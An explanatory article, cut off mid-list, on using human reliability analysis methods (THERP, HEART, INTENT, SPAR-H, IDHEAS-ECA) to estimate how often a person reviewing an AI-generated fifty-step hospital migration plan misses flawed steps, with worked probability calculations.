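# Human reliability analysis and the miss rates of people who review AI-generated plans

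## What is being estimated when a person reviews a plan step

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for identifying the ways a person can fail at a task and estimating the probability of each failure. It began in nuclear weapons assembly and nuclear power, and has since spread to other work where a mistake can kill, such as air traffic control. Its handbooks list error probabilities for common tasks, including the probability that a person checking someone else's work will miss an error in it.

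A company can now ask a language model for a fifty-step plan and have an employee approve the steps before any are carried out. The employee's miss rate is the probability that they approve a step when it is wrong. An analyst who has no measurements of this rate might take it, or at least a starting estimate, from a human reliability analysis (HRA) table. Whether that is reasonable depends on how closely approving a plan step resembles the checks that the tables describe.

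### Why risk assessments needed numbers for people

The tables exist to fill a gap in the risk assessment of plants. In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts draw the sequences of events that could lead from a small fault to serious damage, and estimate how probable each sequence is. To do this, they need the probability of success or failure at every branching point. Boring (2012) explains in *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* that engineering knowledge usually supplies this number for a pump or a relay. Where an operator has to act, analysts need the probability that the operator will fail. Without these probabilities, the assessment would leave out much of the risk. Forester, Cooper and colleagues (2009), in *An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis*, cite industry data that attribute 51% of 180 significant events in nuclear power in 1983 and 1984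 to human performance problems.

In an example from a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, calculate the probability that operators fail to isolate a reactor's coolant system from the system that removes leftover heat. The operators fail if they do not restore signal power (probability 0.01), do not restore control power (0.01), or leave both of two valves open. They fail to close valve 1 with probability 0.01 and valve 2 with probability 0.5, so both stay open with probability 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Adding the three probabilities gives 0.025, which goes into the plant model in the same way as the failure probability of a pump.

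Alan Swain of Sandia Laboratories, the American weapons laboratory, presented the first formal method of this kind at a Human Factors Society symposium in 1962. He called it the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). According to Boring, Swain and his colleagues collected data on human performance through the 1960s, mainly to support the reliability of nuclear weapons assembly. By 1975 he had applied the method to reactors in WASH-1400, a large US safety study. Swain's *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1978) describes how he and Henry Guttmann were expanding the human error analyses of WASH-1400 into a handbook with a mathematical model, procedures and "derived human failure data".

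The final version of Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* came out in 1983, four years after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its main purpose was to give analysts what they needed to do the human part of a plant risk assessment. It was also meant to help users recognise equipment, procedures and working practices that make errors likely, so that a plant could improve them.

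The word "derived" in Swain's summary matters because serious accidents are rare, so there was little direct evidence of how people behave in them. Boring says that HRA often had to rely on expert judgement. It also had to use performance data outside the settings where researchers first gathered them. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) still lists scarce data and reliance on expert judgement among the field's main limits. Applying a checking figure from a reactor to an AI-generated plan would be another extrapolation of the kind HRA analysts have always made, though a large one.

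### The terms of an estimate

The human error probability (HEP) is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for that error. If operators misread a gauge 3 times in 1,000 readings, the HEP is 0.003. Kelly and Boring roughly place ordinary performance between 1 error in 100 and 1 in 1,000, exceptionally good performance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and poor performance at 1 in 10 or worse. They add that regulators are tempted to push the figures lower, and that doing so is unrealistic.

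An analyst usually begins with a nominal human error probability (HEP), the value that a table gives for a type of task before any adjustment for the specific case. The analyst multiplies the nominal HEP by an error factor to get the upper uncertainty bound, and divides it by the same factor to get the lower bound. Kelly and Boring give the example of a nominal HEP of 0.001 with an error factor of 5. The bounds are then 0.005 and 0.0002, so the upper bound is 25 times the lower bound even before any adjustment.

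Next the analyst adjusts for performance shaping factors, which are conditions in the person (skill, stress) or the surroundings (noise, a badly designed control) that raise or lower an HEP. There is no agreed list. Boring found that the methods then in use each considered between one and fifty factors.

The last adjustment is for dependence, the degree to which one failure makes another more likely. The two valves in the training example show how large its effect can be. If the operators had a 0.01 chance of leaving valve 2 open regardless of what happened at valve 1, the chance of leaving both open would be 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Because the chance rises to 0.5 once they have left valve 1 open, the chance of leaving both open is 0.01 × 0.5, or 1 in 200.

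HRA also covers people who catch errors. Kelly and Boring class a second checker as a recovery action, meaning something that corrects the failure of another action, alongside alarms and automatic safety systems. A person who approves an AI system's plan does the same job, except that they are checking an AI's work instead of a colleague's.

### How far deployed AI systems rely on reviewers

The systems at issue are AI agents, in which a language model carries out a task over many steps by choosing actions, using software tools and reading the results. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 development teams between April and November 2025. Of the 306 valid survey responses, 86 concerned systems in production or in a pilot. Of these systems, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, 47% ran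 fewer than five, and 74% relied on human evaluation. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a study of how agents fail on long tasks, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) repeat the 68% and 74% figures and warn that what human oversight can achieve depends on the reviewers' workload and the evidence they have.

Both percentages are based on fewer than 86 answers because respondents could skip questions. Sixty answered the question about steps and 31 answered the one about evaluation, so the 74% represents about 23 systems. The evaluation question also allowed several answers, and about 52% of respondents named a language model acting as judge, often alongside human checking. Pan and colleagues describe the 74% as systems that depend "primarily" on people, but a question that allows several answers cannot establish that. The term "evaluation" also covers both testing during development and approval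 in live use.

The interviews describe work closer to plan review. Teams told Pan and colleagues that in production, agents suggest actions and experts approve them. On one team, an agent that helps keep online services running recommends actions, and engineers carry them out by hand. Other teams have a language model score each response, then send an expert the low-scoring ones and a random sample of the rest. All of these findings come from a sample that leans towards the researchers' professional networks, and they ask readers not to treat the figures as fixed estimates of prevalence. It seems safe to conclude that many deployed agents stop often for a person, but the exact share is unknown and may have shifted in a year of fast change.

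Stopping for human review helps only if the reviewer notices the error. Wang and colleagues examined the records of 95 failed agent runs to identify which kinds of safeguard could have observed the error and acted on it. Human review could have done so in 31 runs, but it was not the most direct remedy in any of them. The count is rough because a language model made these judgements from a written protocol, and nobody re-ran the agents with a reviewer in place. It covers runs in which a reviewer would have had the error in view. HRA might help estimate how often the reviewer would then have noticed it.

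### A fifty-step plan

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system for a plan to move its patient records to a new data centre, and the system writes one with 50 steps. Each step has a 2% chance of being flawed, a figure assumed for easy arithmetic. One member of the hospital's IT staff reviews the plan, approving or rejecting every step before anyone carries it out. This is stricter than the practice Pan and colleagues describe, where a person may see the work only after several steps.

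Three steps from this plan will serve as examples.

Step 12 sets the new archive to delete X-ray images after seven years, but the hospital's written retention policy requires keeping them for ten. This is a lookup step because the reviewer can find the flaw by comparing the step with a written requirement, if they open the policy and read the right line.

Step 23 allows six hours overnight to copy 40 terabytes of records over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. Forty terabytes is 320,000 gigabits, which takes 32,000 seconds, or nearly nine hours, even if the link runs at full speed throughout. The copy will still be running when the morning clinics open, but six hours looks plausible to a reviewer who does not do the calculation. This is a recomputation step, because the reviewer finds the flaw by redoing a calculation or a measurement.

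Step 41 shuts down the old database two hours after the new one goes live. The laboratory's blood analysers still send their overnight results to the old address, so once the old database is off, those results will not reach the doctors who ordered them. This is a judgement step because no policy forbids it and there is no sum to redo. To catch the problem, the reviewer has to foresee the consequences of the step, and that requires knowing or suspecting something about the laboratory that the plan does not mention.

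### The miss rate and the figures people confuse with it

The miss rate is the probability that a reviewer passes a step given that the step is flawed, written P(pass | flawed). It is a human error probability (HEP) in which only the flawed steps count as opportunities for error.

Counts make this easier to follow. Imagine that the hospital's reviewer works through 20 such plans, or 1,000 steps, with a miss rate of 10% and a 5% chance of rejecting a step that is in fact sound. Both percentages are invented for the illustration. On average the results would be these:

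| | Reviewer passes the step | Reviewer rejects the step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed steps | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Sound steps | 931 | 49 | 980 |

If 20 of 1,000 plan steps are flawed and the reviewer misses 2 of those 20, the miss rate is 2 out of 20. The chance that a step is flawed is 20 out of 1,000, which depends on the AI system that wrote the plan and not on the reviewer. A better model would lower that chance but might not change the miss rate.

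The chance that a step is flawed and the reviewer misses the flaw is 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 2 steps in 1,000. This is the figure that matters to the patients, but a manager who reports it as the reviewer's error rate will give 0.2%, one-fiftieth of the 10% of flaws the reviewer actually misses. Wang and colleagues separate the same two probabilities for language models that judge other models' work. They multiply the probability of a wrong output by the probability that the judge accepts it when it is wrong, and insist on measuring the second probability by itself, since a judge with high overall accuracy can still accept a large share of wrong outputs.

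The table shows that overall accuracy can be badly misleading. The reviewer decides 949 of the 1,000 steps correctly, or 94.9%. A colleague who approved every step without reading it would score 98%, because 980 of the steps are sound, but would have a miss rate of 100%.

Small per-step probabilities add up over a whole plan. If flaws arise independently, the chance that a 50-step plan contains at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The chance that the reviewer misses at least one flawed step is about 9.5% at a 10% miss rate and about 39% at a 50% miss rate. Independence is a simplifying assumption. Wang and colleagues treat calculations of this form as only a baseline, and they cite experiments in which planting errors in a model's earlier output made its later output less accurate. If flaws cluster in the same way within plans but still average one per plan, more plans will have no flaws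 and the rest will have several each.

The false alarm rate is the probability that the reviewer rejects a step, given that the step is sound. In the table, it is 49 out of 980, or 5%. It has to be reported beside the miss rate because a reviewer can reduce either one to zero by letting the other rise. Someone who rejects every step never misses a flaw, but also prevents the hospital from moving its records. When flaws are rare, even a modest false alarm rate can make most rejections mistaken. Of the 67 steps that the reviewer rejects, 49 are sound, so nearly three in four rejections send someone to repair a step that had nothing wrong with it. This gives the reviewer some reason to object less often.

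A single miss rate for the whole plan would also average over unlike tasks. Looking up a retention period, redoing a bandwidth calculation and thinking of the laboratory's analysers have little in common except that each ends in an approval, and HRA tables list values by type of task. The analyst therefore needs a separate estimate for each kind of step.

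## Finding a starting value in the THERP checking table

Swain's method, THERP, lets an analyst make these separate estimates. The analyst breaks a task into small actions, looks up each action's error probability in the handbook's tables, and combines the results. One table covers people who check other people's work, so it is the obvious place to look for a reviewer's miss rate.

### From a task to a probability

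Bell and Swain (1983) explain the method step by step in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*. Their worked example is a small loss-of-coolant accident, in which a reactor's cooling circuit leaks. Some operators respond from the control room, and another works outside it.

The analyst starts with a task analysis. They visit the plant and have operators talk through the job until they could do it themselves, or at least follow every part of it. The analyst then lists each action in a table, along with the ways it could go wrong. An operator can leave an action out (an error of omission) or do it incorrectly (an error of commission).

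To check step 12 of the hospital's plan, the reviewer has to open the retention policy, find the line on X-ray images and compare the number of years. The reviewer could make an error of omission by never opening the policy, or an error of commission by reading the line for a different kind of record. Bell and Swain warn analysts not to assume that people always do what they should, so the list of possible failures should include not opening the policy.

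Next the analyst draws an event tree, a diagram that splits in two at each action, with success on one side and failure on the other. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that path, and adding up the paths that end in failure gives the total. The earlier training example, in which operators had to restore two power supplies and close at least one of two valves, has three such paths:

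- The operators fail to restore signal power: 0.01.
- They restore signal power but not control power: 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099.
- They restore both but leave both valves open: 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0049.

The total is 0.0248. Adding the three failure probabilities gave 0.025, which is slightly too high because it counts some cases twice. The difference is trivial when errors are rare, but checking errors are not rare. If a reviewer has an independent 0.5 chance of missing each of two flaws, addition gives a probability of 1 that they miss at least one, while the tree gives 0.75.

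The analyst takes a nominal HEP for each failure from the handbook, from better data if they exist, or from expert judgement. If no handbook entry describes the task exactly, Bell and Swain allow the analyst to use the value for a similar task or extrapolate from it. They count tasks as similar if the person has to behave in a similar way, even if the equipment is quite different. This rule is the only basis for applying a nuclear plant's checking table to the review of an AI-generated plan. In Bell and Swain's experience, judging whether two tasks are similar takes someone skilled in the study of human performance.

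The analyst then adjusts the nominal HEPs for performance shaping factors. If a plant labels its controls badly, for example, the analyst moves the HEP towards its upper bound. Next, the analyst accounts for dependence, which the handbook grades in five levels from zero to complete.

The analyst next accounts for recovery factors, such as alarms and second checkers, by multiplying the probability of the error by the probability that nobody catches it. Bell and Swain often leave this step until late, so that the analyst can skip it for errors already too unlikely to matter. This shortcut does not work for plan review, because the AI system has already made the error. The reviewer is the recovery factor, and the analyst wants to know how often the reviewer misses the error.

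Finally, the analyst can run a sensitivity analysis, changing one value or assumption at a time to see how much the total changes. In the worked case, Bell and Swain redraw the control-room tree after adjusting for performance shaping factors, after allowing for dependence, and after adding a recovery factor. They then change the values for two of the tasks. Readers can compare the trees to see how much each decision contributed to the result.

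### The values for checking someone else's work

The handbook's checking table gives the probability that a checker will fail to detect an error made by someone else. These are the main values that analysts quote from the 1983 edition, each with an error factor of 5:

| Type of check | Nominal HEP |
|---|---|
| Routine check, using written materials | 0.1 |
| Routine check, without written materials | 0.2 |
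| One-off check with something to alert the checker | 0.05 |
| Check that involves active measurement | 0.01 |
| Check by a second checker | 0.5 |

An analyst should copy the values from the 1983 edition, because those in the 1980 draft's table of checkers' failures may differ. Bell and Swain tied the first version of their procedure to the draft, then revised the procedure to match the final handbook.

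At these probabilities, a routine checker with written materials fails at least ten times as often as someone whose performance is in the ordinary range. The usual explanation is that checkers expect the work to be correct. If an operator sets a valve wrongly once in 300 attempts, the checker sees 299 correct settings for every wrong one. After weeks of finding no errors, a checker can easily glance at a valve and see the setting they expect. The hospital's reviewer is in a similar position, with an average of 49 sound steps for every flawed one.

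Checking is also a passive job, since the checker can finish without engaging with the work. The 1980 draft from Sandia National Laboratories includes a graph of how vigilance changes in passive tasks where there is seldom anything to notice. It also has a table for daily inspection rounds, in which an inspector who misses something out of place one day is less likely to spot it on each following day.

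The differences between the rows fit this explanation. Compared with a routine checker, someone who has some reason to suspect a problem misses half as many errors. Someone who has to take a measurement misses a tenth as many, perhaps because they then have a result of their own to compare with the work. A second checker misses half the errors that reach them, presumably because they know that someone has already checked the work. But the pattern is weak evidence for the explanation, because the people who chose the values may have had it in mind.

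### Where the numbers came from

Bell and Swain say that most of the handbook's human error probabilities are extrapolated from data on tasks outside nuclear plants that called for similar behaviour, rather than from direct counts of the errors checkers missed. They defend this by arguing that the same cues, interpretations and responses can occur in both places, so the only significant difference may be the name of the facility. But they also acknowledge that few recorded error rates were available, and that nobody had validated the models in the strictest sense.

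The data Swain and his colleagues gathered in the 1960s went into the Sandia Human Error Rate Bank. Boring notes that other researchers had collected much of the available evidence to improve the design of particular systems, so it was not a general record of human performance. Boring still thinks using it to predict errors elsewhere had merit and led to plausible and valid predictions as more data accumulated.

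The 1980 draft from Sandia National Laboratories sorts its sources into nuclear plants, plant simulators, process industries, industrial and military records, field studies, laboratory experiments with artificial tasks, and expert opinion. The chapter on these sources has headings for specific data on reading displays, recording readings, operating valves and using manual controls. It also comments on errors of judgement, but has no heading for checking other people's work. This suggests that the checking values relied more on expert judgement than the values for reading a dial did, though the headings alone are not conclusive.

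According to the draft's abstract, its probabilities should be adequate for judging the relative merits of different equipment, procedures and working practices within a plant, and for "gross comparisons among plants". An analyst could therefore use the checking table to argue that reviewers should measure things instead of just reading about them. Using it to promise that a particular reviewer will miss exactly one flaw in ten would go well beyond that claim.

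Bell and Swain tell analysts to replace the handbook's values whenever they find better data. In 1983 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was planning a data bank and collecting error rates from realistic simulator exercises. Bell and Swain expected this work to make the estimates considerably less uncertain and less subjective.

### What an error factor of 5 means

Dividing and multiplying 0.1 by an error factor of 5 gives bounds of 0.02 and 0.5. Someone checking routine tasks with written materials might therefore miss between one in 50 and one in two errors.

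Bell and Swain explain that the bounds approximate the 5th and 95th percentiles of the HEPs expected across all the situations in which people perform that action. If an analyst could measure the miss rate in 100 different workplaces, about five rates would fall below 0.02 and about five above 0.5. The bounds are meant to cover differences between people and workplaces that the table does not otherwise take into account. Experts set them by judgement rather than calculating them from a sample of checkers, so they are not statistical confidence limits.

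The width of the range matters a great deal for the hospital's 50-step plan:

| Miss rate | Chance of passing at least one flawed step |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 39% |

A hospital might accept a 2% chance without further precautions but refuse to go ahead at 39%, in which case it could not decide what to do from the table alone.

There is a further complication in how to read the central value. Analysts usually treat a nominal HEP as the median of a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the HEP follows a bell curve. Half of the workplaces would then have a miss rate below 0.1 and half would have one above it. The rates in the lower half cannot fall below zero, but those in the upper half can rise a long way, and this pulls the average above the median. The calculation takes two lines:

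σ = ln(5) / 1.645 ≈ 0.98

mean = 0.1 × exp(σ²/2) ≈ 0.16

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations between the median and the 95th percentile of a bell curve. The mean is the right figure for predicting the average number of missed flaws. For the 20 flawed steps in the earlier example of 20 plans, the mean gives about 3.2 misses, while the median would give 2.

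The lognormal distribution also gives impossible probabilities for the largest values. For a second checker, the upper bound would be 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and about a quarter of the distribution would lie above 1, so an analyst has to cut it off there.

### Stress and inexperience

The nominal values assume experienced staff under normal conditions. For other cases, the handbook has a set of multipliers that depend on the level of stress, the person's experience and the type of task. A step-by-step task is one in which the person follows a fixed routine. In a dynamic task, they have to make decisions or keep track of several things at once. The 1983 multipliers are usually given as follows:

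| Stress | Type of task | Experienced | Novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Any | 2 | 2 |
| Optimum | Step-by-step | 1 | 1 |
| Optimum | Dynamic | 1 | 2 |
| Moderately high | Step-by-step | 2 | 4 |
| Moderately high | Dynamic | 5 | 10 |
| Extremely high | Step-by-step | 5 | 10 |

For dynamic tasks under extremely high stress, such as when the person's life is threatened, the handbook replaces the multipliers with fixed HEPs of 0.25 for experienced staff and 0.5 for novices (less than six months in the job).

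Suppose the hospital's reviewer joined three months ago and is under moderately high stress from a heavy workload. If reviewing the plan counts as a step-by-step task, the miss rate for a routine check with written materials rises from 0.1 to 0.4. If it counts as a dynamic task, the miss rate rises to 1.0, meaning the reviewer misses every error. The analyst could defend either classification, because the review includes both routine work, such as comparing a number with a policy, and less routine work, such as keeping track of how 50 steps affect one another.

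THERP also doubles the error rate under very low stress, because people with too little to do pay less attention. This might apply to a reviewer who spends the afternoon approving steps that are nearly all sound, and would raise their miss rate from 0.1 to 0.2. But if the 0.1 is already high because checkers seldom find anything wrong, doubling it may count part of that effect twice.

### Applying the table to the three example steps

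Step 12, the lookup step, sets a retention period of seven years when the hospital's policy requires ten. The closest row in the table is a routine check using written materials, with a nominal HEP of 0.1. The behaviour is similar by Bell and Swain's standard, because in both cases a person checks something against a document.

This holds only if the reviewer opens the policy. A reviewer who neither opens it nor already knows the retention period will almost certainly miss that seven years is wrong. The value of 0.2 in the row for checking without written materials is too low for this case, because a checker can catch four errors in five without a document only if they already know the correct state, as an experienced operator might know which way a valve should be set.

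An event tree can take this into account. Assume, purely for illustration, that the reviewer opens the policy 70% of the time and always misses the flaw otherwise. The miss rate is then:

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37

Most of the 0.37 comes from cases where the reviewer never opened the policy. The tabled 0.1 may already reflect some checkers who had the written materials but did not consult them. If so, the calculation counts those failures twice, and 0.37 is too high.

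Step 23, the recomputation step, allows six hours for a copy that needs nearly nine. A reviewer who redoes the calculation produces an independent number and compares it with the one in the plan, much as someone checking by active measurement would. The table gives a miss probability of 0.01 for active measurement, with bounds of 0.002 and 0.05.

The value of 0.01 applies only when the reviewer does the calculation. If the reviewer does it half the time and accepts six hours as plausible the rest of the time, the miss rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01, or about 0.5. Having the AI system show its working would not help much if the reviewer only read through it, because that would be a routine check with a nominal HEP of 0.1. The hospital could use 0.01 only if it made sure that the reviewer worked out the copying time independently, for instance by requiring them to enter their own answer before they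 can approve the step.

Step 41, the judgement step, shuts down the old database while the laboratory's analysers are still sending results to it. None of the rows fits, because each describes a checker who can compare the work with a known correct state or measure it, and a checker of step 41 can do neither. Even the row for a one-off check doesn't fit, although a hospital seldom moves its records. Its value of 0.05 applies only when something has alerted the checker, and nothing in the plan draws attention to the laboratory.

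The rest of the handbook is not much help either. According to Bell and Swain, most of its HEPs concern actions that follow rules, and there was relatively little information about errors of interpretation or decision-making. The 1983 edition adds models for estimating the probability of a correct diagnosis, but they are intended for operators working out what is wrong with a plant from its displays after a disturbance. The reviewer of step 41, however, has to suspect a problem before anything has gone wrong.

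When the information behind an estimate is poor, Bell and Swain recommend a bounding analysis, which asks how much difference the unknown value could make. Suppose that the hospital's plan consists of 30 lookup steps, 10 recomputation steps and 10 judgement steps, each with a 2% chance of being flawed. Suppose also that the reviewer opens every policy and redoes every calculation, so that the tabled values of 0.1 and 0.01 apply. The expected number of missed flaws per plan is then:

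- Lookup steps: 30 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.06
- Recomputation steps: 10 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.002
- Judgement steps: 10 × 0.02 × the unknown miss rate, or between 0 and 0.2

The total is between 0.062 and 0.262 missed flaws per plan. If the reviewer misses more than 31% of the flaws in judgement steps, they will miss more flaws in those 10 steps than in the other 40 combined.

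## Adjusting for conditions with HEART, SPAR-H and IDHEAS-ECA

THERP has no row that fits step 41, which shuts down the old database while the laboratory's blood analysers still use it. Later methods start from broad kinds of task or mental work, so an analyst can always find a starting value. They also rely much more on adjustments for the conditions in which a person works.

Suppose the hospital's reviewer has never moved patient records before and is short of time, and their written review instructions do not include a step for finding out which equipment still uses the database. An analyst could apply each method to this case and compare the results.

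### HEART

Jerry Williams proposed the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) in 1985. The analyst chooses one of nine generic task types, each with a nominal HEP, and then adjusts for whichever of 38 error-producing conditions are present. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, describe it as a fairly quick method that suits any industry where human reliability matters. Analysts usually quote these nominal HEPs:

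| Generic task type | Nominal HEP |
|---|---|
| Totally unfamiliar task, done at speed with no real idea of the consequences | 0.55 |
| Changing or restoring a system in one attempt, without supervision or procedures | 0.26 |
| Complex task that needs a high level of comprehension and skill | 0.16 |
| Fairly simple task, done quickly or given scant attention | 0.09 |
| Routine, highly practised, rapid task that needs little skill | 0.02 |
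| Changing or restoring a system by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 |
| Completely familiar, well-designed routine task, done by a trained person with time to correct mistakes | 0.0004 |
| Responding to a system that has an automated supervisor to interpret its state | 0.00002 |
| Any task that fits none of these descriptions | 0.03 |

Each error-producing condition has a multiplier, which is the most that the condition could raise the HEP. The analyst judges what proportion of the full effect is present, between 0 and 1, and calculates:

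effect = (multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1

If the proportion is 0, the effect is 1 and the HEP stays the same. If the proportion is 1, the effect equals the full multiplier. The analyst multiplies the nominal HEP by the effects of all the conditions present.

Bell and Williams give multipliers of about 17 for unfamiliarity with a task and about 11 for time pressure. Suppose the analyst judges that a tenth of the first and a fifth of the second apply to the hospital's reviewer:

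- Unfamiliarity: (17 − 1) × 0.1 + 1 = 2.6
- Shortage of time: (11 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 = 3
- Together: 2.6 × 3 = 7.8

The miss rate then depends on which type of task the review is:

| Task type | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.02 × 7.8 | 0.16 |
| Simple, given scant attention | 0.09 × 7.8 | 0.70 |
| Complex | 0.16 × 7.8 | 1.25 |

A probability cannot be greater than 1, so the analyst has to cap the last result. HEART's formula has no upper limit, and it gives values above 1 whenever a high nominal HEP is combined with a few strong conditions.

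Each task type is defensible. Approving steps may be routine for someone who does it every day. A reviewer who hurries through 50 steps gives each scant attention. But catching the flaw in step 41 is complex, because it takes a good understanding of how the hospital's systems depend on one another. The analyst has to decide whether to classify the task as the reviewer does it or as the reviewer would need to do it to succeed.

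The proportions are also a matter of judgement, because no instrument can measure how unfamiliar someone is with a task. If the analyst chose 0.3 for unfamiliarity instead of 0.1, its effect would rise from 2.6 to 5.8, and the estimate for a routine task from 0.16 to 0.35.

### The 2016 revision of HEART

Critics of HEART complained that Williams had never released all the data behind his multipliers. Bell and Williams reviewed about 25,000 papers and other sources from the previous 30 years to see whether the multipliers still held. They kept 180 papers, accepting only studies with at least ten people in each condition, participants who resembled the working population, and usable error counts rather than just reaction times.

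They kept 32 of the 38 original multipliers, raised six, and added two conditions:

| Condition | Original multiplier | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| High emotional stress | 1.3 | 2 |
| Inconsistent displays and procedures | 1.2 | 3 |
| Disrupted sleep, for every 24 hours of sleep lost | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Poor or hostile environment | 1.15 | 2 |
| Each unnecessary extra team member | 1.03 | 1.2 |
| Age, for every ten years between 25 and 85, in recall, recognition and detection tasks | 1.02 | 1.16 |
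| Distraction or interruption | Not included | 4 |
| Time of day, from the best hour to the worst | Not included | 2.4 |

The multipliers for unfamiliarity and time pressure did not change, so their combined factor is still 7.8. But if colleagues keep interrupting a reviewer and the analyst sets the proportion at 0.5, distraction multiplies the miss rate by 2.5, which raises the estimate for a routine task from 0.16 to 0.39.

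The evidence for the multipliers is uneven. Bell and Williams kept a multiplier if they found new support for it or found nothing to challenge it. For example, they kept the one for conflict between short-term and long-term objectives, although nobody had researched it systematically. The only new study behind the multiplier for extra team members found that people were 1.29 times as likely to fail a driving test when another candidate was present. Williams was also reviewing his own method, and his company paid for part of the work. Bell and Williams found another 160 papers that might bear on the nine task types. They thought the types looked well supported but wanted further scrutiny of how the HEPs are distributed.

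### Counting a condition twice

HEART multiplies the effects together, so an analyst who counts one difficulty under two headings can greatly inflate the result. This can easily happen with the hospital's reviewer, because the task type with a nominal HEP of 0.09 already describes someone who works quickly. Multiplying that HEP by 3 for shortage of time counts the hurry twice and raises the estimate from 0.23 (0.09 × 2.6) to 0.70.

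HEART also has separate conditions for unfamiliarity (×17) and inexperience (×3). A reviewer who has never moved patient records could meet both. If the analyst adds inexperience at a proportion of 0.5, the estimate for a routine task doubles from 0.16 to 0.31, even though nothing about the reviewer has changed.

A common teaching example has the same weakness. An inexperienced operator has to follow a procedure to isolate a bypass in a plant, a task with a nominal HEP of 0.003. The analyst adjusts for inexperience (1.8), a technique that is the opposite of the usual one (6), misjudgement of the risk (3.4), conflicting objectives (2.2) and low morale (1.12). Together these multiply the HEP by about 90, to 0.27. But the operator may misjudge the risk because they are inexperienced. If so, leaving out the factor for misjudgement would lower the estimate to 0.08.

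### INTENT and errors of decision

HEART can produce a number for step 41, but only by treating it as another complex task. *INTENT* (Gertman, Blackman and colleagues, 1992) tried to directly estimate the probability of decision errors, in which someone carries out a wrong decision exactly as intended.

They found no figures for such errors in a database of nuclear plant failures, so they examined more than 250 incident reports from 1985 to 1990 and listed 20 errors. Seven human factors specialists then estimated how probable each error would be in the best and worst conditions they could imagine. One of the errors is that someone doing quality assurance tolerates a discrepancy. The specialists estimated its probability at between 0.0012 and 0.12.

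To find a value within these bounds, the analyst rates 11 performance shaping factors, such as training, workload and supervision, from 1 (least favourable) to 5 (most favourable). Each rating has a weight, and the weights add up to about 100, so the weighted total lies between 100 and 500. A formula then converts the total to an HEP, treating the two bounds as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution. The HEP for the tolerant checker is 0.012 if every factor rates 3 and 0.031 if every factor rates 2. If every factor rates 1, the formula gives infinity, so the analyst has to use the upper bound.

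The weights make little difference. In their worked example, Gertman and colleagues accidentally combine the bounds for one error with the weights for another, but the correct weights still give 0.011 because most of the weights are similar. The choice of error matters far more, and it is difficult for step 41. A checker who tolerates a discrepancy has seen it and let it go, which is why this error is listed under attitudes that lead people to get round the rules, but the hospital's reviewer has not seen anything wrong. Another error on the list, poor judgement because of excessive task demands, has bounds of 0.029 and 0.29. With every factor rated 2, it gives 0.15, five times the estimate for tolerating a discrepancy.

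All of these values are expert opinion. Gertman and colleagues advise analysts to use them carefully until field data can replace them.

### SPAR-H

David Gertman and Harold Blackman also led the work on SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis), which dates from 2005. Kelly and Boring list a forerunner from 1994 in their timeline of HRA methods. SPAR-H is much simpler than INTENT, with only two nominal HEPs. Diagnosis (working out what is going on and deciding what to do) has a nominal HEP of 0.01, and action (carrying out the decision) has one of 0.001. If a task includes both, the analyst adjusts each value and adds the results.

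There are eight performance shaping factors:

- available time
- stress
- complexity
- experience and training
- procedures
- ergonomics, including the design of displays and controls
- fitness for duty
- work processes

The analyst chooses a level for each factor, and each level has a multiplier. The multiplier is 1 for normal conditions and can be below 1 for good conditions.

Reviewing step 41 is almost entirely diagnosis, since the only action is to click "approve" or "reject". Suppose the analyst rates the step as highly complex (×5), the review instructions as poor (×5) and the reviewer's stress as high (×2). The uncorrected HEP is then 0.01 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 0.50.

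When three or more factors are adverse, SPAR-H has a correction that keeps the result below 1:

HEP = (nominal HEP × product) / (nominal HEP × (product − 1) + 1)

= 0.50 / (0.01 × 49 + 1)

= 0.34

The correction amounts to multiplying the odds of an error instead of its probability. A nominal HEP of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 50 gives odds of 50 to 99, which is a probability of 50/149, or 0.34. As the product grows, the probability approaches 1 but never reaches it.

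Because the correction applies only from the third adverse factor onwards, adding a third factor can make a reviewer appear more reliable. Suppose that the review instructions are incomplete (a multiplier of 20) instead of poor. With high complexity, the product is 100 and the HEP is 1. High stress doubles the product to 200, but the correction now applies and the HEP falls to 0.67.

The factors can overlap in SPAR-H too. Poor instructions can make a task more complex, and a complex task can be stressful. If the analyst thinks the reviewer's stress comes entirely from the complexity, they might leave stress out. Only two adverse factors would then remain, so the estimate would be 0.01 × 25 = 0.25.

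The choice between diagnosis and action has a larger effect. An analyst who sees approving steps as following a routine might classify the whole review as action. With the same three adverse factors, the corrected HEP is then 0.048, about one-seventh of the diagnosis estimate.

### IDHEAS-ECA

The newest of the methods comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which wanted to cover situations that older methods did not, such as setting up emergency equipment outside the control room. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* appeared in 2022. Instead of types of task, it has five cognitive failure modes:

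- Detection: the person does not notice or gather the information they need.
- Understanding: they have the information but do not make correct sense of it.
- Decisionmaking: they understand the situation but choose the wrong response.
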